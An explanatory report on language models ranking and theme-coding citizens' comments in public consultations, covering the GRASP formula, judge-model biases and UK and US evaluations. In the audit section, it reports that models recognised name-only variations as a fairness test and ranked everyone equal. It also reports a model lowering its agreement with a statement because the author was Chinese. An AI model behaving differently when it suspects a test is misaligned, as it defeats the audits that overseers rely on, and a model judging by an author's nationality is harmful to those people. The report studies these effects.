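The order is c, a, b. If nobody had posted c, then b would come first, with a strength of 1.00 against 1 / 1.8 = 0.56 for a. The reply about the cost of taxis (c) therefore moves the night workers' argument (a) ahead of the objection to it (b).

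GRASP measures what Misra and colleagues call structural sufficiency. An argument is structurally sufficient if, for every argument that attacks it, some other argument in the debate attacks the attacker. An argument with no attackers qualifies automatically. In the example, a and c are structurally sufficient and b is not, because no argument attacks b's attacker, c. The formula measures structural sufficiency by degree instead of as a yes or no.

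The same attack scores always produce the same ranking, so anyone who has the scores can check the result. The researchers prove that the strengths settle on a single set of values, but only when alpha and beta are small. With alpha at 1, the proof covers only debates in which the attack scores against any one argument total no more than 0.25, which excludes even the bus example. However, the condition is stricter than necessary, and the calculation settled on every artificial graph the researchers tested.

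### How much the formula helps

The six models' attack scores agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.95 between most pairs of models. The resulting rankings were much closer together than before.

| | Direct ranking | GRASP |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau, separate arguments | 0.337 | 0.623 |
| Kendall's tau, multi-turn debates | 0.309 | 0.626 |
| Pairs in a different order, separate arguments | 33% | 19% |
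| Pairs in a different order, multi-turn debates | 35% | 19% |
| Top-3 overlap, separate arguments | 0.385 | 0.509 |
| Top-3 overlap, multi-turn debates | 0.410 | 0.487 |

The argument about search warrants, which had ranged from 5th to 20th, came first with five models and second with the sixth. But agreement on the top of the list improved much less than agreement on the whole list. Tau roughly doubled, while the top-3 overlap rose by only 0.08 to 0.12. The top-3 figures matter more for a platform whose visitors read only the first screen, and they suggest that changing the model would still replace much of what those visitors see.

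It also isn't clear that the attack-and-defence structure produced the improvement. Direct ranking of 40 arguments uses one answer from the model, while GRASP uses 1,560, and combining many noisy judgements usually gives a steadier result. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), people hardly agreed about which side of a single exchange was more persuasive (an agreement score of 0.188, where 1 is perfect), yet the overall ranking of 22 debaters was stable. Pairwise comparison with the Bradley–Terry model might have raised agreement just as much, but Misra's agreement results compare GRASP only with direct ranking.

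GRASP also changes the criterion, from general strength to structural sufficiency. To separate the two changes, the researchers gave the models the definition of structural sufficiency and asked them to rank the whole list by it. Tau was 0.393 for separate arguments and only 0.064 for multi-turn debates, which would mean that models cannot apply the criterion without the formula. However, the results for this baseline ("RAW+SS") contain an error. In the 40-argument debates, the model furthest from the consensus ranking has a reported average distance of 3,597 from it, but the distance counts pairs in a different order, and 40 arguments make only 780 pairs. The error may also affect the tau values, so they are weak evidence.

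*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. The study used 19 debates from an online encyclopedia of arguments and the three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*, for which maps of the attacks and supports already existed. A formula similar to GRASP's turned each map into a ranking. Four older models then read the arguments without the map and ranked them by logical strength and by their relations to one another. With plain instructions, their rankings hardly matched the formula's, with an average tau of 0.09 for the encyclopedia debates and 0.08 for the play. When the prompt included three solved examples and told the models to list the attacks and supports first, tau rose to 0.42 and 0.26. The models did better on the act with 11 arguments than on those with 33 and 39. A model tracking many attacks and replies at once seems to lose some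 of them, which is a good reason to ask about them one pair at a time.

For 10,000 arguments, GRASP would have to request almost 100 million attack scores, which would cost about $100,000 at a tenth of a cent each. Misra and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest filtering out pairs of arguments that are unlikely to interact.

### What the formula rewards

GRASP gives an argument that nothing attacks a strength of 1, whatever its content. Only arguments whose attackers have been answered can score higher. GRASP comes close to sorting arguments from least to most attacked, with a correlation of about −0.96 between an argument's position and the total attack against it. Direct rankings were almost unrelated to that total.

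GRASP can favour arguments that avoid the main dispute. In one published example, from a debate about giving young people's votes more weight, the argument was that secure blockchain voting could handle votes of different weights without tampering. With GRASP, four models ranked it first, one second and one third. In direct ranking, the same models placed it between 17th and 39th out of 40. The argument doesn't address whether unequal votes would be fair, which is presumably what most people would want to discuss, and it may have few attackers partly for that reason.

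A false statement that nobody contradicts also keeps its full strength, because every argument starts with the same strength. Starting better-supported arguments at a higher strength could remedy this, but someone would have to decide which arguments are better supported. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026) calls it an open question how to set starting strengths in large real-world discussions.

The settings also affect the ranking. If beta were 0 in the bus example, so that defences counted for nothing, a would have a strength of 0.65 and fall just behind b, at 0.67. The researchers found almost the same agreement between models with a beta of 0.25 and slower updating as with their own settings. But whether an argument should get credit because someone else has answered its critics is a question about how a debate ought to work, and it can't be settled by measuring agreement between models.

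The formula also favours the larger side. Suppose three comments support a plan and one opposes it, they are otherwise alike, and each attacks every comment on the other side at 0.5. With the published settings, each supporting comment ends up with a strength of 1.13 and the opposing comment with 0.37. This is because the opposing comment has three attackers, while each supporting comment has one attacker and two defenders. The effect could not appear in Misra's debates, which had equal numbers on both sides, but most public consultations are not balanced like that.

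Participants could exploit this by posting the same comment many times. If nobody answered them and the platform didn't limit how much one author's posts could count, ten copies of the comment about taxis, each attacking a at 0.8, would lower a from 0.56 to 0.11. Participants could also post an easily refuted objection to their own argument and then refute it. If the objection attacked at 0.8 and the refutation at 1, an argument that started at 1.00 would rise to 1.06.

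Misra and colleagues stress that GRASP doesn't measure truth or persuasiveness, and they tested whether its scores predict which side people find convincing. They used 6,967 online debates with reader votes. The side with the higher total strength won 49% of the time in the test set, no better than chance, and the difference in strength was almost uncorrelated with the margin of victory (−0.009). For this test, though, an older and much smaller language model produced the attack scores by estimating how likely two texts were to contradict each other, so poor attack scores could explain part of the result. The study gives no reason to expect arguments at the top of a GRASP list to persuade people more than those at the bottom.

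### Agreement and accuracy

Checking a platform's model against a second one can be misleading, because models may share a preference that people do not have. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B judged which of two replies to hate speech was more coherent. Their agreement with each other, measured by kappa, was 0.764, but OLMo's agreement with human experts on the same task was only 0.214. Similarly, in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, the judge models consistently rated GPT-4o's legal arguments the least persuasive, but neither of the two human experts did.

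Disagreement between two models is a useful warning that one may be a bad judge, but agreement doesn't show that they are right. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of chatbots for which users had a clear preference. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear verdict on 14 pairs, and only seven of those verdicts matched the users' preference. When Claude Haiku 4.5 also had to reach the same verdict, seven of the eight remaining verdicts were right, but 15 pairs had no verdict. Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, and one of their shared verdicts was wrong. Han and Kim recommend having people judge a small sample to see which model's judgments are closest to theirs.

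People's judgements are an imperfect standard too. Han and Kim describe an analysis by the team behind the same voting site, in which twelve models judged 1,460 pairs of answers. When all twelve chose the same answer, the user had chosen it only 60.6% of the time. Some of the disagreement could come from a bias that the models share, and some from users who voted carelessly or had unusual tastes. With only one vote per pair, there is no way to tell how much each contributed.

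### From generated debates to real consultations

Misra's figures are hard to apply to a consultation, mainly because the models ranked generated arguments rather than comments written by citizens. Real comments can be one angry line or two pages of personal history, and many make several points at once or repeat what others have said. These differences could raise or lower agreement between models. Agreement should be higher when models compare a detailed objection with an insult than when they compare the generated arguments, which were all similar in length and style. But real comments also contain more features that models could weigh differently, such as humour, personal experience and spelling mistakes.

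Misra and colleagues tested the attack scores on 152 human-written arguments from a debating website whose editors had paired each one with a counterpoint. The models gave these counterpoints an average attack score of 0.756, compared with 0.382 for the other arguments on the same page. The counterpoint had the highest score for 23% of the arguments and was among the top five for 67%. Models can therefore recognise many direct rebuttals, at least in edited text. The test did not involve ranking the arguments.

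*Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) studied a related task, in which models play the part of citizens. It compared rankings of real policy proposals based on the simulated citizens' choices with rankings based on real participants' choices. The correlation between the two depended on both the model and the country.

| Country | Lowest correlation among three models | Highest |
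|---|---|---|
| Chile | 0.370 | 0.691 |
| France | 0.520 | 0.818 |
| Brazil | 0.133 | 0.669 |

A Gemma model predicted people's choices most closely in Chile and France, and a Qwen model did in Brazil. A platform that relies on a test from another country might therefore choose the wrong model. Predicting choices is different from judging how good an argument is, but both produce a ranking that an organiser might use.

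Nobody has measured how the choice of model affects which arguments are selected on a live platform either. Comments on a live platform arrive over weeks and people reply to what they have seen, so an early ranking could influence which arguments get answers. With GRASP, those answers would then change the next ranking. Small differences between two models' rankings on the first day could lead to quite different debates, or participants' replies could even out the differences. A fixed set of finished debates can't show which is more likely.

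Misra's study also doesn't report which side gains when the model changes. A tau of 0.34 could arise if all six models divided the top places equally between supporters and opponents but chose different arguments from each side. It could also arise if some models favoured supporters and others favoured opponents, which would be far more serious in a public consultation. The researchers chose five examples of GRASP moving an argument up the ranking, and all five arguments support their motion. That may be a coincidence, since five examples are too few to reveal a pattern. But every argument in the dataset is labelled by side, so anyone with the rankings could count how many supporting and opposing arguments each model puts at the top.

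## Which views and kinds of writing gain from a model's ranking

Random differences between judge models favour neither side in the long run, but even a small systematic preference can give one side most of the top places. Suppose a city receives 5,000 comments for a plan and 5,000 equally good ones against it, and the model's scores on each side follow a bell curve. If the model adds a fifth of a standard deviation to every supporting comment, supporting comments will take about two thirds of the top ten places. With half a standard deviation, they will take about 85%. The effect is this large because the top ten come from the far end of the curve, where a small shift in scores greatly changes each side's share of the comments.

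No one appears to have published an experiment in which current models rank citizens' comments of matched quality for and against a policy. Researchers have tested political leaning and the effect of authors' names on political texts, but not in rankings of comments. The evidence on input order, length, style, dialect and machine-written text comes mostly from other material, such as film recommendations, scientific papers and school essays, so applying it to civic arguments is an inference.

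### Political leaning

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a matched test. It measured how readily four open-weight models accept arguments from users with different politics. Another model wrote arguments from different political standpoints for and against 62 political propositions, which let the researchers compare left-wing and right-wing reasons for the same position. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because it extends the power of the state. People checked a sample of the arguments for comparable quality. The simulated users then argued with each model for five turns.

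| Position defended | Left-wing user | Radical right user | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive | 80.1% accepted | 45.9% | 68.4% |
| Conservative | 37.0% | 10.8% | 26.7% |

Both the position and the reasons given for it affected whether the models accepted an argument. For the same position, the models accepted left-wing users' arguments 13.6 percentage points more often than those of ordinary right-wing users, after adjustment for other factors. After one turn, the models had already accepted 40.3% of arguments for progressive positions and 7.3% of those for conservative ones, so persistence doesn't explain the gap between positions.

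However, a fair judge can disagree with a well-made argument and still rank it highly, so a prompt that asks only about quality might produce a smaller gap.

The same study showed the models both sides of real debates from the website Debate.org, which is closer to pairwise comparison. The models preferred left-wing debaters in 61% of their debates and right-wing debaters in 33% of theirs. The debaters were not matched for skill, but the human voters' choices varied much less with the debaters' politics. The models agreed with the human voters on the winner only 56.9% of the time.

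Part of the leaning comes from the text that models learn from. Elbouanani's team trained copies of one model, Qwen3-8B, on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model. The Wikipedia copy accepted left-wing users' arguments 13.1 points more often than right-wing users'. The Grokipedia copy accepted left-wing users' arguments 1.2 points less often, which is almost no difference. A supplier's update could therefore remove a leaning that a platform had already corrected for, and the correction would then favour the other side.

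Most research on models' politics examines the views they express or the text they write. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, had eight models answer 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. All eight gave more emphasis to socially libertarian and economically left-wing arguments. The same lean may not appear when models rank arguments, because a model can write one-sided answers and still rank a good argument for the other side highly.

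A model's own politics depend on how researchers measure them. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models clustered left of the parliamentary centre. Barmettler then asked leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referenda, using the government's official summaries. The eight that answered agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right. These eight had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with the Centre party on the questionnaire, but they agreed with the Centre party 22 points more than with the Social Democrats on the referenda.

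Two of those models rarely voted for change. Grok 4.20 voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. If the same tendency affected how they rank arguments, opponents of any new plan would be ranked higher, whatever the plan's politics. Nobody has tested this, and a left–right questionnaire would not detect it.

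### Place in the input list

A language model reads a list in sequence, so its judgement of one argument can depend on what came before it. *Ranked by Position* (2026) measured this by moving one film through every place in a list of candidates and keeping everything else the same. For films not relevant to the user, the average output rank differed by about three places between the best and worst input positions. Films ranked highest when they started in the early-middle positions and lower when they started at the beginning or end.

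Other models favour different positions. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed thousands of choices between two descriptions of the same item. Llama 3.1 70B picked the first description 92% of the time in one run, and GPT-3.5 picked the second 89% of the time in another. In the median run, order decided 40% of the comparisons. Newer models may be less affected by order. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), five recent models ranked job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients in lists of four, and being listed first improved a person's rank by only 0.11 of a place. But those lists were much shorter than Misra's debates, which had up to 40 arguments, and a consultation may have thousands.

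Whether this bias favours anyone depends on how the platform orders comments in its prompt. If it lists them by date, early commenters always get the same positions, so submission time affects the ranking again. Shuffling the comments prevents anyone from having a lasting advantage. But *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) found that giving items equal exposure across positions does not necessarily make a model's rankings consistent. Each ranking may still be partly arbitrary, even if the process is fair on average. Combining rankings from several shuffles helps, but *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) notes that such methods need much more computation.

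### Length, confidence and claims of support

Judge models tend to favour longer texts. *MMReview* (2025) found that models gave higher scores to longer scientific papers, but human reviewers did not. A preference for length is hard to interpret in civic comments, because a comment with three good reasons is usually longer than a comment with one. A platform could test for a length bias by adding sentences that repeat a comment's points and checking whether its rank rises.

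The effect of confident wording has been easier to isolate. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used a model to write a more confident and a more cautious version of each of 504 scientific papers, while trying to keep the content the same. Six models then reviewed both versions, and each gave the confident one the higher score more often, by a factor of between 1.3 and 7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference. For 21% of the papers it would have accepted only the confident version, and for 2.8% only the cautious one.

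Most of this seems to come from the models penalizing caution. The cautious versions had about nine times as many hedging words as the originals, and all six models scored them lower. Only two models scored the confident versions clearly higher than the originals. If the same holds for civic comments, "Ending the late buses will strand night workers" would outrank "Ending the late buses might leave some night workers without a way home", although the second is probably more accurate.

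A model can agree closely with human reviewers and still have this bias. On the original papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores more closely than any other model's did, and more closely than the reviewers' scores agreed with one another.

Models also respond to claims that other people agree. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions with known answers, adding cues such as "The majority of respondents chose Option B" or an appeal to leading experts. None of the models resisted every type of cue. Having a second model check the first one's reasoning often helped. When the questions included appeals to authority, a check by GPT-4o raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy from 66.5% to 82.8%. But when the user stated a preferred answer, the same check lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 64%.

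These were factual questions, so the figures don't apply directly to civic arguments. But consultation comments are full of such cues, like "everyone on my street agrees" and "as a doctor, I can tell you". Some are relevant evidence, while others are just assertions. A platform that puts vote counts in the prompt adds another cue.

### Language and dialect

Informal language can lower a model's rating of a text even when the meaning is clear. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how two open-weight models grade different writing styles. In mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, informal phrasing such as "u gotta take away 5" hardly affected the grade. In essays, the models consistently marked down informal language and non-native phrasing. Judging an argument is more like grading an essay, which is a reason to expect a similar penalty in a public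 consultation.

Macharla Vasu's team found that non-native style had much less effect. Papers with the narrower vocabulary and simpler phrasing typical of second-language writers scored almost the same as papers in a native style. But the rewriting instructions ruled out grammatical errors, so the test doesn't measure how models treat the mistakes many people make when writing quickly in a second language.

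A model's instructions can change how it rates a dialect. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) asked seven models to rate Straattaal, a way of speaking common among young people in Dutch cities. When told to answer as members of the group that speaks it, all seven rated it more positively than standard Dutch. When told to answer as outsiders, they rated it less favourably. A prompt that asks a model to judge comments "as an experienced civil servant" may therefore affect whose comments it ranks highly.

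In consultations held in several languages, a neutral text can fall closer to one side of a debate depending on its language and topic. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, asked 11 models to write cases for and against 14 political topics in 16 languages, along with neutral passages, and measured where the neutral passages fell between the two cases. Language, mostly in combination with the topic, accounted for 62% of the systematic variation, and the choice of model for only 12%. The pattern was similar across models, so switching models would not remove it. A single correction for each language would not work either, because the direction of the shift depends on the topic.

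This systematic variation was small compared with the effect of wording. Differences between prompts on the same topic in the same language accounted for 88% of all the variation. The study also measured what models write rather than how they rank comments. Its results still suggest that a bilingual city should check whether equivalent comments in its two languages get similar ranks before combining them in one list.

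### Machine-written text

Many people now use chatbots to draft or polish their comments, and judge models may favor those comments. Żatuchin's data come from a 2025 experiment in which five models chose between human-written and machine-written descriptions of products, scientific papers and films. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

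The models did not clearly favour their own writing. Żatuchin estimates the extra preference for a model's own text at about 2 percentage points, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to just under 5. One explanation in earlier research is that models favour text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it. If so, a platform can't remove this preference by choosing a judge model from a different company than the one behind the chatbot most participants use.

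Models' preference for machine-written text does not appear in every test. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a judge model rated unlabelled machine-written stories above human ones, while human judges did not. But in *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models comparing unlabelled literary passages chose the machine-written one about half the time. They chose it 41% of the time when it was labelled as the work of an award-winning AI, and 61% of the time when it was wrongly labelled as the work of a person.

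A preference for machine-written text may be justified. Community Notes is a feature of the social network X that lets users add corrections to posts and rate one another's notes. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all considered model-written notes more helpful on average than human-written ones. A chatbot can also help someone who has a good point but writes badly. But rewarding polish could lower the ranking of equally good points from people who wrote their comments themselves.

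### Authors' names and the design of audits

Models can rate the same political statement differently when the stated author changes. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on social and political topics under ten descriptions of the author. When no author was given, average agreement was above 90%. All four agreed less when the author was "a person from China". DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from a person from China. The reason it gave was that a Chinese person should not hold that view.

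Newer models show smaller average effects, but an average can hide larger effects on individual texts. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three current models score four of his own texts from 0 to 10, changing only the name in the file's title. Gemini 4 Argon scored the texts an average of 0.05 points lower under the name "Chen" than under "Sergey", but it scored one text 0.24 points higher under "Chen" and another 0.35 points lower. A platform can avoid much of this by removing names before the model reads the comments, although the comments may still reveal who wrote them.

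Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, which used 40,726 requests to five models, also tested whether names suggesting different races and genders changed how the models judged otherwise identical applications. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed an effect after correction for multiple testing. Being listed first gave an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on rankings, though the difference between the two isn't statistically reliable. The evidence against a demographic effect is strongest for hiring. For loans and emergency care, the rankings were too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as one reported earlier for charitable aid.

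The audit also shows how a standard test can miss a bias. When the applications in a list differed only in the names, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood, the models ranked them all equal and usually described the comparison as a test of fairness. The researchers therefore had to vary the quality of the applications to disguise the test. A city that tests its ranking tool with copies of one comment under different names could likewise get a perfect result that is a poor guide to how the tool behaves in normal use.

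Small changes in a question's wording can also change the result of an audit. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) tested eight models on 200 stereotypes, using five equivalent wordings. In 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement, the model's choice changed at least once. Some of that was ordinary variation between runs. In a like-for-like comparison, 10.5% of choices changed across three different wordings, and 6.3% changed when the same question was asked three times. Spreading the same number of requests over many prompts, instead of using a single prompt, cut the average error in the bias estimates from 10.6 points to 1.9.

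A model used to measure political balance may itself be biased. The three judge models in *PoliticsBench* (2026) gave a left-leaning text an average score of 50, a right-leaning text −62, and a text meant to be balanced 15.5. If that last text really was balanced, the judges' scores were skewed to the left, and a set of comments they scored at zero would lean somewhat to the right. Vohra and Ravikiran recommend that auditors use several question formats, plant differences of known size to check that the test can detect them, and check that the groups being compared have equally good material. Their own first check on wording seemed to show a large racial effect, but the effect disappeared once they compared the same applications.

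### Whether the biases cancel out

One response to these problems is to combine many judgements. *Generative AI voting* (2026) simulated more than 50,000 voters with language models in 363 real elections, and found that fair collective choices can withstand the models' biases and inconsistencies. Proportional methods worked best. One of these, equal shares, gives every voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they support. The models in the paper stand in for voters, especially people who would otherwise abstain, whereas a single model that ranks everyone's comments does not draw on such a variety of voters.

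Averaging several judge models would help with some biases but not others. Suppose each model's score for a comment is

score = quality + shared preference + the model's own error

Averaging nine models with independent errors reduces the typical error to a third but leaves any preference they share unchanged. The evidence suggests that much of models' political preference is shared. All four of Elbouanani's models favoured left-wing users, and all eight of Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's models leaned the same way. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found a different shared pattern in seven reward models, which score answers during chatbot training. The seven were largely similar in which demographic groups' opinions they matched best (average correlation 0.67), but the best-matched people were from the American South and had less formal education. Models that score text therefore cannot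 all be described simply as left-leaning.

A model's biases can also average out across topics but still affect a single consultation. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found no general tendency for models to side with one demographic group when labelling contentious content, with differences of at most about 5 points. But within each dataset, the models usually sided with the same group. A consultation on a single issue, such as a bus route, is more like one of these datasets than their average.

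A platform could limit political bias by reserving places for supporters and opponents and having the model rank each group separately. But Elbouanani's results suggest that the model might still rank certain reasons higher within each group, so that readers would see left-wing objections to a tax rise but few right-wing ones.

Human moderators have biases too. Popov describes an experiment in which human referees rated a paper as clearer and more original when a Nobel laureate had signed it. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that human reviewers give lower ratings to abstracts in non-native English, but non-native English hardly affected the models in their own study. A model might therefore treat participants who write in non-native English more fairly than a person would.

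A model can also represent typical opinion at least as well as one person does. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, 288 people judged arguments about banning single-use plastics, and GPT-5-mini matched the rest of the group at least as well as an individual member did 84.1% of the time. The result doesn't show whether the model ranked arguments for the ban above arguments against it more often than people did.

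## How models sort public comments into themes

After a debate closes, most comments reach officials only as part of a count, such as how many people raised cost and how many raised safety. Language models can now do most of the sorting needed for these counts, but studies seem to disagree about how well they do it. In a US study, four models almost never gave a comment the same theme, while UK government evaluations found that models sort comments about as consistently as people do.

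### From comments to a table of themes

Suppose a city has received 1,000 comments on its plan to stop the buses at eleven. Theme coding then takes four steps:

1. **Generate themes.** An analyst or a model reads comments and notes the points people make, such as "night workers can't get home" or "empty buses waste money".
2. **Merge them.** Overlapping points become one theme with a title and a short description.
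3. **Assign comments.** The analyst or model goes through all 1,000 comments and ticks the themes that each one mentions.
4. **Count.** The report lists the themes by how many comments mention them.

People usually build the list of themes from a sample of responses. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) mentions internal guidance that recommends reading 100 to 200. The department's tool instead runs language models over all the responses several times, in a different random order each time, and merges the resulting lists. Officials edit the merged list after reading a random sample of responses. The tool then decides which themes each response mentions by a vote across several model runs.

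The theme list matters most, because nobody can count a point that has no theme. Merging themes can also change their ranking. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 comments mention cost, 220 mention night workers, and another 180 mention the danger of walking home. With three separate themes, cost comes first. If the analyst merges the last two into "getting home at night", that theme comes first with 400 comments.

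A final report may show readers only the most common themes. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which reviewed water regulation in England and Wales, asked people what they most wanted from the water system. For the 361 people who chose "other" and explained their answer, it published the top five themes: nationalisation (19%), safe and clean water (16%), climate resilience (11%), holistic water management (10%), and regulation and accountability (9%). Those shares add up to 65%, so at least about a third of the answers mentioned none of the five.

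### Four models and 1,260 comments

Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, tested how much the themes depend on which model sorts the comments. They used 1,260 public comments on a US Department of Agriculture rule about the foods that shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits. The rule affected about 260,000 shops and 47 million benefit recipients.

Four models labeled every comment with its stance, for or against the rule, and its main argument in one or two words. The researchers ran each model once with each of five wordings of the prompt: a minimal instruction, a version with headings and bullet points, one with near-synonyms, one that told the model to act as a senior policy analyst, and one with extra explanations and examples.

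In a separate test, the models had to choose the main argument from a list of 17 categories. Nutrition researchers had developed the list for a 2018 study of the same comments. Najera's team checked the models' answers against 150 comments it had labelled itself.

| Model | Stance accuracy, free labels | Average number of themes, free labels | Theme accuracy with the 17 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
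| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.5% | 232 | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.7% | 237 | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.3% | 162 | 55% |
| Mistral Medium | 95.6% | 137 | 41% |

Mistral Medium was the best model at identifying stance but the worst at identifying themes. An agency that tested only stance, which is the easiest to score, might therefore have picked the worst model for sorting arguments. The models' stance accuracy differed by only four or five comments out of 150. Their theme accuracy differed much more, and chance variation between runs does not explain the differences, because each model labelled the comments ten times with the list and its theme accuracy typically varied by only one to three percentage points.

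When the models could write their own labels, all four agreed on the theme of 18 comments, or 1.4%. They disagreed less than this figure suggests, because they often used different words for much the same thing. For one comment that all four read as opposing the rule, their labels included "Reduced Access", "Access Loss", "Access Concerns" and "Food Access". Najera and colleagues counted this as deep disagreement, though an official would probably put all four labels under one heading.

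On average, two runs of the same model with different prompts shared 13% of their combined labels, compared with 3% for runs of two different models. Changing the model therefore changed the labels more than rewording the prompt did. But even a single model used mostly new labels when the prompt changed, and because no model was run twice with the same prompt, it is again unclear how much of that change was due to chance.

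Some of the differences in labels would matter to an official. A convenience-store worker objected that the rule would force shops to keep a set number of each product on display, so that fresh food would spoil. GPT-5.4 labelled the comment "small store burden", Gemini "inventory waste", and the other two models "small business impact". A department might relax the rule for perishable food if it saw many comments about waste, or exempt small shops if it saw many about small businesses.

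### What a fixed list does to the disagreement

Agreement rose sharply when the models had to use the 17 categories.

| How the four models labelled a comment | Free labels | 17 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Two different themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four different themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Disagreed on stance | 6.3% | 8.7% |

Najera and colleagues argue that the list hides disagreement between models without resolving it. The convenience-store comment still makes several points, but a model has to fit it into a category such as "cost-benefit argument" or "perishability". Two models that interpret the comment differently may choose the same category, so the difference disappears from the record. The list also makes the comments look more alike. The variety of themes was equivalent to an even spread over 36 to 64 themes with free labels, depending on the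 model, but only about five with the list.

The argument is right about comments like this one, but the figures don't show how common such comments are. A list also removes disagreements that are only about wording, which is one reason to use one. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to merge synonyms among the free labels before comparing them with the list. They did this only in a follow-up with 40 comments, in which the models could revise their labels after seeing one another's. The result depended heavily on the merging. When software alone decided which labels meant the same thing, 50% of Llama's revised labels counted as new ideas, compared with 30% after the researchers merged more labels by hand.

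Overlapping categories in the list may explain some of the remaining disagreement. The categories for supporters include "food access", "access to healthy food", "nutrition", "health" and the relationship between nutrition and health. A comment that fresh fruit in the corner shop would help prevent diabetes fits most of these, but each model had to choose one. Allowing several themes per comment, as the UK tools do, would probably have raised agreement.

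The study covers a single rule, and 475 of its 1,260 comments are near-copies of nine campaign letters, which leaves fewer than 800 distinct texts. The theme accuracy figures also rest on one reading of the 150 test comments. The numbers could be quite different on a more divisive subject, or if several people labelled the comments.

### Consult and its reviewers

Consult, the UK government tool built by the Incubator for AI team, proposes a list of themes for each question. Officials edit and approve the list, and a language model then assigns the responses to those themes. According to UKAuthority's *i.AI claims early success for Consult AI tool*, Consult used OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2025.

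The incubator has tested Consult on several live consultations. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) covers a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures that received more than 2,000 responses. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) for the Department for Work and Pensions describes a larger test on a disability benefits consultation, in which 125 reviewers checked 87,738 answers to 17 questions. The incubator's *Insights* page and the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* give results for the Independent Water Commission, which received more than 50,000 responses.

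All three tests use a score called F1, which gives partial credit and equals 1 for a perfect match. Suppose Consult assigns themes A and B to a response, and the reviewer thinks the right themes are A, B and C. Consult assigned two thirds of the reviewer's themes, and the reviewer accepted all of Consult's. F1 combines the two shares as 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1), which is 0.8.

| Consultation | Responses the reviewer left unchanged | F1, Consult and a reviewer | F1, two reviewers or groups |
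|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland | 60% | 0.76 | not measured |
| Water Commission | 64–69% | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Work and Pensions | 73% | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The order of the themes changed little. In the Work and Pensions test, the reviewers' corrections moved a theme half a place on average, and only four of 140 themes moved more than two places. That count leaves out themes found in fewer than 5% of the responses to a question, because small changes in their numbers can move them a long way. In Scotland, where the count included every theme, some moved up to five places.

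A small change in the order of themes can change which view a minister is told is the most common. Makinson and colleagues used one Scottish question to illustrate how stable the order was, and no theme in it moved more than one place between Consult's ranking and the reviewers'. But the top two themes swapped places. Consult counted 318 responses for theme A and 277 for theme B, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329.

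The UK government also makes an unfair comparison. It reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of Water Commission reviewers almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This favors Consult because it could match either group, while each group could match only the other. The figure to compare with 55% is the 64–69% of responses where a reviewer made no change, which still puts Consult ahead but by much less.

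### Points that no theme covers

Consult was poor at detecting missing themes. In Scotland, it could label a response "Other" if the list of themes didn't cover the reason given. It used that label 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. The reviewers sometimes used it by mistake or to mark a negative comment, but other times they used it for new points. In about a third of the cases where a reviewer added "Other", Consult had recorded that the person gave no reason.

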